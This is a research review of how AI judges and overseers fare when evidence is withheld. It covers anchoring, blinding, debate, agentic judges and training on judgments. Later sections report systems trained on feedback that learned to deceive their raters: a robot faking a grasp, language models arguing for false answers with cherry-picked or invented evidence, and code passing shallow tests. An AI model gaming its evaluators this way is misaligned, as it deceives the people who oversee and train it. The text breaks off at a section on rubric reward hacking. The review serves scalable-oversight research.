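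The judges may rely on a shortcut when they catch faults from the texts. They seem to treat resemblance between two documents as a sign that one replaced the other. When the two RFCs had nearly identical titles, GPT-5.5 caught all 33 faults but also flagged eight of 33 decoys. When the titles differed, it caught 13 of 15 faults and flagged no decoys, while Gemma caught only two of the 15 faults. The shortcut works well for RFCs but might fail for a contract amendment that looks nothing like the original contract.

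The experiment covers one collection and one kind of error, citing a document that another had replaced entirely. In real records, missing links also follow patterns rather than occurring at random. For example, links to the most recent amendments may be missing. The three authors worked independently of any university or employer, and an AI assistant from Anthropic, which also makes Claude, drafted the hypotheses and wrote the test software. However, the correct answers came from the RFC index, and the authors have released every judge's replies, so others can check the scoring.

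Judges can struggle when information is missing from the output they are rating, as well as when it is missing from the record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges that compared an AI-written clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They could check what the note contained but were near chance at noticing what it left out. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note made up part of this shortfall.

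### Earlier scores and other judges' complaints

Judges may also receive material that is not evidence about the output. For example, a system that revises a draft several times may pass the previous draft's score to the next judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an earlier score on eight judges, which rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text, but they did not tell the judges this.

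Average scores fell for all eight judges, and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero for seven of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Results for two of the three Llama models barely changed.

Anchoring usually means that an estimate moves towards a number someone has just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment, people guessed that 25% of African countries were in the United Nations after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. The evidence for anchoring in AI judges is mixed. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was shown an earlier score, but an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, lower earlier scores led to lower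 new ones. In the writing case, the judge may have reacted to being told that an earlier attempt had failed. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together.

Another test used 441 human-labelled items from a system that checks messaging campaigns against rules. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. On the 219 items the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

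A warning to disregard the earlier label prevented that loss of accuracy, and the judge was correct 74.4% of the time with or without the label. But on the summary, a similar warning barely changed the fall in the score (0.46 points instead of 0.43), and asking for step-by-step analysis increased the fall to 0.63. Shah and colleagues' warning may have worked better because it named a specific defect in the record and the judge could see contrary evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out earlier scores where possible.

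An earlier judge's complaint can spread in the same way. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor read the reports of a chain of agents and decided whether their work contained a defect. It claimed no defect in any of 7,996 defect-free cases in which no agent had reported one, which shows only that the auditor didn't invent defects. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor also claimed a defect in 34.6% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 74.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

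### The discussion that preceded an answer

In systems of several agents, one agent may revise its answer after reading the others' views. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, asked whether a judge should see those views too. An agent answered a factual question alone, then answered it again after reading the views of six invented people. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Judges rated the agent's final answer from 1 to 5 twice, once with the six views and once without. Because the answer was the same both times, any systematic difference between the ratings came from the judge.

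The discussion did affect the agents' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a text classifier gave an average probability of 14% that an agent's answer supported the wrong claim when the agent had seen no other views. This rose to 33% when the agent had seen six wrong views. If a judge also reacts to the views, its scores combine their effect on the agent with their effect on the judge.

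To measure the judges' reactions, Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the score for answer i from judge j depends on

μ = α_j(θ_i − β_j) + γ_j d_i.

Here θ_i is the answer's quality, β_j is the judge's severity and α_j is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad. The last term applies only when the judge sees the discussion. In that term, d_i is 1 if all six people were right, 0 if they split and −1 if all were wrong. Seeing six correct views multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by e^γ, and seeing six wrong ones divides those odds by e^γ.

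| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

On TruthfulQA, showing judges six wrong views from peers nearly halved Mistral's odds of giving the same answers a higher rating and raised Gemma's by about 39%. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, which judged only that dataset, moved in the same direction as Gemma (−0.10 and −0.17). A study using Mistral would therefore find more damage from wrong peers than one using Gemma.

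The sign of γ does not show which judge was right. A judge that raised its rating might have been persuaded by the wrong views to accept an answer that repeated them, or it might have given extra credit to an answer that resisted them. The model doesn't separate these cases. The discussions were also artificial and most of the judges were small, so stronger judges might react differently to real debates.

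Guerra and colleagues compare their design to clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often don't know who received the treatment, because their expectations could influence the assessment. The discussion is the equivalent of the treatment in their experiment. They do not conclude that judges should never see the discussion, since it may help judges understand an answer.

### The case for blinding a judge

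Forensic scientists have debated the same question about people. A suspect's confession makes it more likely that a fingerprint from the scene is theirs, but it does not change how similar the two prints are. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, sets out a definition of relevance from the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Let E be what the examiner observes in the prints, H the hypothesis that they come from the same person and A the alternative. Context C is irrelevant to the examiner's task if

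P(E | H, C) = P(E | H) and P(E | A, C) = P(E | A).

The confession meets both conditions, but the fact that the print came from a curved surface does not, because the curve changes how a matching print would look.

Irrelevant context can influence examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

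The argument for withholding a confession from an examiner is that the jury will also count it. If the examiner declares a match partly because of the confession, a jury that hears about both will treat them as two independent pieces of evidence. A hypothetical example with two AI judges shows the size of this error. Each judge flags 80% of faulty answers and 20% of correct ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by four. If half of all answers are faulty and the judges err independently, an answer flagged by both is 94% likely to be faulty. If the second judge merely repeats the first, its flag adds no information, and the probability is 80%.

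Thompson also shows how quickly a reported match weakens as evidence when examiners lower their threshold for declaring one. He fitted a model to data on fingerprint examiners and calculated how many times more likely they were to declare a match for prints from the same person than for prints from different people. At their usual threshold, the ratio was about 500. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation halved the ratio. At a still lower threshold, examiners identified 88% of true matches and 2.2% of false ones, and the ratio was about 39.

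Clinical trials provide some direct evidence for blinding. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled 83 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had rated the same kind of outcome. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were about 14% more favourable to the treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found this distortion for subjective outcomes, but found it negligible when subjective and objective outcomes were pooled. By analogy, an AI judge that rates helpfulness is more open to bias than one that checks a total.

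### The case against it

Some forensic scientists reply that context makes examiners more accurate. Thompson accepts that this can happen even while the legal system as a whole becomes less accurate, which is called the criminalist's paradox. The paradox depends on someone combining the examiner's report with other evidence, so that the context is counted twice. If an AI judge's verdict is final and nobody else will use the earlier score, this double counting doesn't occur, and a genuine earlier score may help. Kapetanovic and colleagues used random scores, which could only do harm, but they note that earlier ratings can help human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings are noisy.

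The medical evidence for blinding is also weaker than its customary use suggests. For yes-or-no outcomes, Pitre and colleagues found only one estimate of the effect of blinding assessors that adjusted for other differences between trials, and it showed no clear effect.

Blinding can also remove evidence that the judge needs. Mohammadi's judge flagged 33% of correct runs when it saw only the agent's final reply, and none of 100 when it saw and checked every step. The amendment record was similarly useful when it was correct. Hiding a model's reasoning from the judge during training addresses a different concern, which is what the model learns from the judge's reaction.

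A compromise is to change the order in which the judge sees information. *Biased and Biasing* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which forensic examiners study the evidence before they see the suspect's reference material or other context. Guerra and colleagues suggest that AI judges could likewise rate an answer before seeing the discussion, then report whether the discussion changes the rating, though they do not test whether this improves accuracy.

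Separate calls make this easy with an AI judge, because later material cannot influence the blind verdict. In the deleted-links experiment, a developer who sent a person every fault or decoy on which Gemini's verdicts with and without the record disagreed would have sent 22 of the 24 faults with deleted links and six of the 48 correct decoys.

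## Experiments in which the judge obtains the missing evidence

A developer who suspects that a judge is missing evidence may not be able to supply it. Researchers have tried two other ways to get the evidence to the judge. In a debate, two parties who have read the source argue for different answers, and the judge decides from what they say and quote. An agentic judge looks for the evidence itself by running searches, opening files or executing code before it gives a verdict.

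### Arguments about a story the judge has not read

Most experiments on debate with a hidden source use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) chose hard questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge picked an answer after seeing only the transcript, which was limited to 900 words.

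They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The consultant argued for the correct answer in half the runs and the wrong one in the rest, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position, although a real assistant may be right far more often.

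The last two columns of the table show how much of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it each method closed:

share closed = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without the story) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without it).

| Judge | Without the story | Consultancy | Debate | With the story | Share closed by consultancy | Share closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
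| AI | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 13% | 62% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% | 45–62% | 70–97% |

The human shares are ranges because no human in the study judged with access to the story. The 89% ceiling comes from the people who had annotated QuALITY, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the true ceiling could be close to 100%. In that case, debate closed 70% of the gap. The researchers also selected their human judges, training 30 people and keeping the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their choices well.

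People did better than the AI judge with every method that hid the story. But the AI judge was 92.5% accurate when it had the story, which was better than people who had only the debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the experiment with other models and added two more datasets in which a text is hidden from the judge. All four of their AI judges were most accurate when they read the text themselves. Three did better with debate than with consultancy or with no help. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than with no help. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model should use the information directly if it can.

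### What persuasion does to the judge

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and having another model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. The AI judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. When both debaters argue well, the one with the correct answer can quote the passage that refutes the other, but a persuasive consultant with the wrong answer has no opponent to do this.

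Letting the consultant pick its own answer is closer to how people use AI systems. When Kenton and colleagues did this, the consultant picked the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text. However, judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges noticed many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some correct ones. Their overall accuracy on these questions was higher without the opponent, which is not surprising, since a judge who always agreed with the consultant would have scored 88%. The opponent would be more useful where the model is wrong more often, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

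### Evidence or argument

The judge can't check claims about a story it hasn't read. A debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot in which that answer is correct, leaving the judge with two consistent accounts and no way to choose between them. Khan and colleagues therefore had a program compare every quotation the debaters used with the story and mark exact matches as verified. They told the judges to trust only verified quotations, but the AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

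To see what this contributed, the researchers ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only and with both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because the arguments helped the debater who was wrong.

Two earlier experiments with people fit this result. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to read a story and defend one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the story, usually too little time to read it all. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, quotations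 and arguments.

Workers were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and quotations, so adding arguments had no clear benefit. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round in which each side answered the other. People performed about equally well with and without the arguments.

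A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges never saw the story, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 91% of debates, they started within five percentage points of 50/50, so almost all of their accuracy came from the sessions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate and consultancy did equally well.

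The positive and negative results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared quotations plus arguments with quotations alone, while Michael and colleagues compared two advocates with one. A second advocate changes which quotations the judge sees, and that can help even if the arguments around them do not. Practice and time may also have mattered, since crowd workers paid per task had less reason than trained debaters to work through an argument.

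Judges needed to see only a small part of the text. In Michael and colleagues' debates, each side could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so one round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Kumar and colleagues' judge did nearly as well with a tenth of its source. But a small part is enough only if someone who has read the whole text picks the right lines.

### Misleading with genuine quotations

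Verification shows only that a quotation is in the text. One of Parrish and colleagues' questions is about how Si, a retired space pilot, showed humility. The correct answer is that he didn't expect to be treated as a celebrity in a smart bar. The other answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending it quoted three real passages, including one in which Si would have preferred a more tangible reward. All three would pass verification, and a judge who saw only that side could easily accept them.

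Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants who kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Khan and colleagues likewise found that mistakes in debate came most often from weak arguments by the correct side, usually because that side had chosen poor quotations. Debate can therefore expose selective quotation, but only if the opponent notices what is missing.

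In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges who could ask the debaters for evidence after each round were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. AI judges became less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate. A judge who has not read the story may not know which question would bring out the missing evidence.

Kenton and colleagues doubt that a quotation checker would be available for the problems that matter most. An expert's claim may rest on years of training or a long calculation rather than on a sentence that a program can match. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verifiable evidence, and suggest that a debate about mathematics or physics might need simulations or experimental data.

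### Debate when nothing is hidden

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that most positive findings about debate come from judges who were not given the material the debaters had. A judge who has the same information as the debaters but is less capable might benefit less from hearing them.

In Kenton and colleagues' other tasks, such as logic puzzles and mathematics problems, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and the results support this objection. Debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than when it answered alone. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In 11 of them, the judge had the decisive evidence but made an error of logic, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the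 flaw in the other side's case.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and collected 507 human judgments on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides without a source document. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not improve their accuracy. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

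AI judges started with much higher accuracy, and their results were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing significance at the 5% level. A judge that already answers most questions correctly has little room to improve through debate, and the debate can lead it to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues had each of the two models look for the point causing their disagreement, then either keep its answer or adopt the other's. They tested this on expert-level questions where the two models had started with different answers and one answer was right. Weaker AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method. They reached 49.2% with ordinary debate, about what they would get by choosing between the two answers at random.

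The improvement may come from the models reaching agreement rather than from better judging. Suppose the models end up agreeing on the correct answer in 50% of cases, agreeing on the wrong one in 20%, and still disagreeing in 30%. A judge that accepts every agreement and guesses otherwise will be right 65% of the time (50% + 15%) without understanding any of the arguments. The method assumes that both models are honest and know roughly how confident to be. If they share a mistake, the judge will probably accept it.

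Two other experiments tested whether debate helps a judge simply because the judge reads a second transcript. In a preliminary test on programming problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave judges the transcripts of two consultants who had worked separately. Compared with one consultant's transcript, this did not detectably help a larger judge and made a smaller judge worse. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared one-turn debates with pairs of consultants arguing for opposite answers. Neither format includes replies, so the two look identical to the judge. Judge accuracy was the same at first, but became higher for debate as the models trained. The models apparently learned to argue more informatively when they had to beat an opponent.

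### Judges that look for evidence themselves

The other approach needs no advocates. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe an ordinary AI judge as a function

ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the output to assess, C is the rest of the prompt and ŷ is the verdict.

An agentic judge works in steps. At step t it has a state s_t, which holds the output and its findings so far. It takes an action a_t, such as a search, and receives a result o_t. It then updates its state,

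s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t),

and after the last step T it gives the verdict ŷ = g(s_T).

Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed. An agentic judge can open the project, find the tests and run them. If one fails, the judge can read the error message and check whether the agent's change caused the failure. The data-processing inequality still limits the judge to the information it has, but that now includes everything it has found, so each useful result raises the limit.

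You et al. distinguish two kinds of evidence that a judge might need to fetch. One is the state of the system an agent worked on, such as its files, its database or the result of running its code. The other is knowledge about the world that the judge lacks, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. They sorted the tools that 34 such judges used and found that code execution and search were the most common.

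These judges also differ in how they choose their next step. Some follow a fixed rule, such as sending mathematical answers to a program and factual ones to a search engine. Others search only when the evidence so far looks weak, or base each step on the previous result. A few run new tests on the software they are judging. Asking the same judge several times and taking a vote is not agentic under You and colleagues' definition, because it adds no new evidence or targeted check.

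### Searching for facts

Search-based fact checking most clearly shows the change from giving the judge evidence to having it search for its own. In *FActScore*, a separate program fetched Wikipedia passages and put them in the judge's prompt, so the judge could not search for better ones. TALE, one of the newer systems that You and colleagues describe, writes its own queries, summarises the results, checks whether they support or contradict the claim, and can then search again.

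The quality of the judge therefore depends partly on the quality of its search. A query that assumes the claim is true may bring up only pages that repeat it, and a search can also miss a correction. You et al. describe a related risk in judges that work in stages, in which an early mistake, such as extracting the wrong evidence, limits every later stage.

Even a good search can find the wrong kind of evidence. An agentic judge that looked up the cost of adding a second floor would find typical prices. It would then flag as wrong the reply that no price could be determined, whether or not the supplied passages gave one. A judge of this task needs those passages, because a web search cannot show what they supported.

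### A test on programming projects

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) introduced the idea together with DevAI, a set of 55 tasks, with 365 requirements in total, in which AI agents had to build AI software. The researchers compared three human experts' assessments of the agents' work with those of an agentic judge and an ordinary AI judge.

According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the agentic judge matched the human assessment about 90% of the time, compared with 60–70% for ordinary AI judges. The human assessment took 86.5 hours and cost $1,297.50, while the agentic judge took about two hours and cost $30.58.

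These figures strongly support the approach, but they measure raw agreement with experts, which does not establish accuracy or correct for chance. An agentic judge also sees different evidence from an ordinary one and works differently, so the gap between them does not show how much the additional evidence contributed. Mohammadi's support-desk experiment separated these effects, and both mattered there.

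Giving a judge more components or tools did not always help. You et al. report that a test removing memory from the original agentic judge suggested that memory brought little benefit and may have spread errors from one step to the next. They also compared five agentic judges on three existing benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same responses as people do, and a judge that can run code has little advantage if the better response is recognisable from the text. You et al. therefore call for benchmarks that test how reliably judges find evidence.

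### What the evidence costs

Debate can take more computation than having the judge read the missing text. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, the debaters drafted 16 versions of each argument. Two debaters over three rounds would produce 96 drafts, each written by a model with the story in its input, and choosing among the drafts would take further computation. The AI judge could have been more accurate by reading the story once.

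The calculation is different for people because judging from a transcript saves them most of the reading. QuALITY's stories run to about 5,000 words and the transcripts to at most 900. Michael and colleagues' debates were also about a third shorter than their consultancies. Debate therefore makes most sense for human judges, or for sources too large for an AI judge to read. It is still unknown whether it would work on a source as large as the scientific literature.

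Using fewer rounds can avoid some of the expense. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after one or two. An agentic judge can also save money by searching only when the prompt lacks the information it needs to decide, but it must then recognise when information is missing.

### Knowing when the evidence is insufficient

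Michael and colleagues gave their judges a reason to think about this. A judge who assigned probability p to the correct answer after asking for t further rounds scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who was 80% sure of the correct answer lost 0.32 points, and one who was 80% sure of the wrong answer lost 2.32. The judge lost only 0.05 points for an extra round, so another round was worth having even if it improved the judge's probabilities only slightly. Even so, in 33% of the mistakes the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. In those cases, the debaters could not respond to the reasoning behind the final choice.

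A judge can also decline to give a verdict. Khan and colleagues approximated this by discarding human verdicts with a confidence below 75% in debates with a fixed transcript. This left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. If accuracy on all the questions was 88%, the judges were right on about 77% of the discarded ones, since (0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 ≈ 0.77. The judges were therefore underconfident in the discarded verdicts, but they were still right more often when they were more confident.

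The AI judge's confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy. Khan and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that GPT-4 Turbo assigned to the two answers, and found it consistently too high. In consultancy, accuracy stayed low even for the verdicts with the highest confidence. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the model sometimes changed its choice but remained more than 98% confident. Such a judge would often not search further if a developer left that decision to it.

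Some agentic judges stop after a planned number of checks. Others stop when several judges agree, when another round leaves the verdict unchanged, or when the evidence seems sufficient. You et al. caution that none of these signals by itself shows that the judge's confidence is justified. For example, a verdict can remain unchanged because every search missed the same page.

Letting the judge answer "insufficient evidence" is a stronger test than discarding its uncertain verdicts afterwards. A researcher could offer this as a third verdict and delete the decisive passage from half of a set of files. A good judge would choose it for the incomplete files and rarely for the complete ones. Offering the option may not be enough, though, since most of Shah and colleagues' judges seldom reported a conflict in their evidence even when they had the option.

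## Experiments that revise or train a model on the judgments

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used an early form of RLHF to train simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. About 900 choices were enough to teach one robot a backflip. Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

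The clips gave raters too little sense of depth to tell a real grasp from a fake one. If the raters had been testing a finished robot, their mistakes would only have made some scores wrong. In training, the mistakes also made the fake grasp more common. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters estimate depth. OpenAI gives no figures, so this example shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

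### Revising answers on a judge's complaints

A model can revise its answer in response to a judge's complaints without any training. Kumar and colleagues ran such revision loops with the blind and informed judges from their earlier comparisons. Automatic checks scored the revised answers, so the judge's mistakes could not affect the scoring.

Their main test used IFEval, the dataset of detailed instructions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 constraints that a program could check. Each model then revised its own responses. The blind judge saw only the response, but the revising model still had the instruction. The table gives the share of constraints met, along with the share of correct answers in two further tests.

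| Feedback to the model | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's complaints | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's complaints | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

For instruction following, the perfect report listed exactly the constraints that the response had failed. For the other two tasks, it stated only that the answer was wrong.

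On instruction following, the model fixed 90 failed constraints when it revised with the blind judge's complaints and 98 when it was only told to revise. But with the complaints it also broke 331 constraints that it had previously met, compared with 56 without them. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331. The model broke the other 146, which the judge had not mentioned, while changing something else.

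For example, a user may ask for a response entirely in lower case. A judge that hasn't seen this instruction may flag the missing capitals as an error, and if the model adds them, it breaks the instruction. The model could have checked each criticism against the instruction, but the results suggest that it often followed the judge's feedback instead.

The informed judge did only slightly better than the bare instruction to revise, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it was better. In a test of report formats on 300 of the responses, its written complaints wrongly listed 52% of the constraints that the responses had met as violated. The model still gained 5.9 percentage points, the same as with the bare instruction, so it must have ignored many of these complaints or acted on them without harm.

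### More rounds and partly informed judges

The same 300 responses also went through three rounds of revision, with new complaints each time. With the blind judge, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. With the informed judge, the share rose to about 92.6%, compared with 89.9% for the bare instruction and 93.1% for the perfect report. The informed judge's advantage over the bare instruction depended on reading each response three times. With a single reading, the share ended at 87.4%.

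A judge that sees only the response is an extreme case. More often, a judge sees the user's request but not the rules in the system prompt. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request without its requirements on format, length, case, keywords and structure, then showed the judge this version and the response. After one round of revision based on the judge's complaints, the share of constraints met fell by 8.0 points, and two repeat runs gave falls of 8.0 and 8.4. The researchers describe this as nearly the same damage as with a judge that saw only the response, but it is about two thirds of the 12.0-point fall in that case. The result was still far worse than with the bare instruction, which raised the share by 5.9 points.

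The model gained 4.2 points when the judge was given a random 63% of the constraints, almost as much as the 4.8 points it gained when the judge was given all of them. This comes from a single run. Developers can also reduce the harm from a blind judge by acting on fewer of its criticisms. Acting only on the most severe one cut the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8.

### Question answering and arithmetic

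On question answering, the blind judge saw the question and the answer but not the supporting knowledge, like a judge that sees a user's prompt but not the retrieved documents. The model's score fell 3.7 points when it revised its answers in response to the judge's complaints. It also fell 3.0 points when the model was told to revise without the complaints, so the loss may come from revising answers that were already correct rather than from the content of the complaints.

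On arithmetic, the model spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions when given only an instruction to revise. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a response to an instruction by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. Another likely reason is that the bare instruction applied to every solution, whereas a judge's report led to revision only when the judge found a fault. The perfect report succeeded partly because it never prompted the model to revise a correct solution.

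Seeing the arithmetic problem helped Gemini only a little as a judge. About 20% of its complaints were correct, compared with 14% when it saw only the solution. The model's accuracy fell by 2.0 points when the judge saw the problem and by 3.7 points when it didn't, but both changes could be due to chance.

The researchers then repeated the loops with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

| Change after one round, in percentage points | Blind Haiku | Informed Haiku |
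|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −9.2 | +7.1 |
| Question answering | −7.3 | +15.7 |
| Arithmetic | −3.7 | +5.7 |

Two more runs reproduced the direction of every change. Blind feedback from either judge was therefore harmful, but the benefit of the source depended on the judge. The large gain on question answering may not come from better judgment alone, because an informed judge's complaint can contain the missing fact and so may pass part of the source on to the model.

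Kumar and colleagues propose that the harm depends mainly on precision, the share of complaints that are correct. This fits the loops, but the evidence is weak. On question answering and arithmetic, three kinds of feedback ranked in the same order by precision as by result, which would happen by chance one time in six. One of the three was also the perfect report, which was almost certain to rank first.

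### Training on human approval

Training a model on judgments changes the model and therefore every later answer, while revision changes one answer at a time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with RLHF changed people's ability to judge it.

One task used QuALITY's long stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, with one correct and one tempting wrong answer to each question. The model chose an answer and argued for it. Raters were given the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The raters were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering and ten students with programming experience. They did not know whether an output came from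 before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model made for the task and once with a general one. The last row covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that raters approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
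| Wrong verdicts by raters | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

Training made the models more convincing, but the share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance even though they could read the story. Their confidence in wrong outputs also rose.

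The raters' comments suggest how this happened. On the stories, the trained models chose evidence selectively or made it up, and argued consistently for false conclusions. In programming, they made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and their faulty programs often passed the raters' tests.

The time-limited raters measured the effect of training but did not supply the reward. The general reward model was trained on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. The task-specific one was trained on human judgments from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. Those judges had no time limit but had not read the stories, so this reward model probably learned from judgments made without the source text.

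For programming, Wen and colleagues had no large set of human ratings, so they built a substitute. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of its official tests, which averaged 34 per problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters. Actual correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49, so training a model to please these raters would have favored a focus on simple tests.

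The models had only 7 billion parameters and were old by 2026, and raters with more time would probably have caught more errors. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate the effect in current models, but the effect appeared under ordinary training, without any instructions or data meant to make the models misleading.

### Training on an AI judge with a rubric

In open-ended tasks, developers can replace the human rater with an AI judge and a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The judge marks which criteria a response meets, and their weighted share becomes the reward. A rubric gives the judge more guidance than a general request to assess quality, but the model can still learn to exploit the judge's errors during training.

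*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum,

J(x, y, R) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε,

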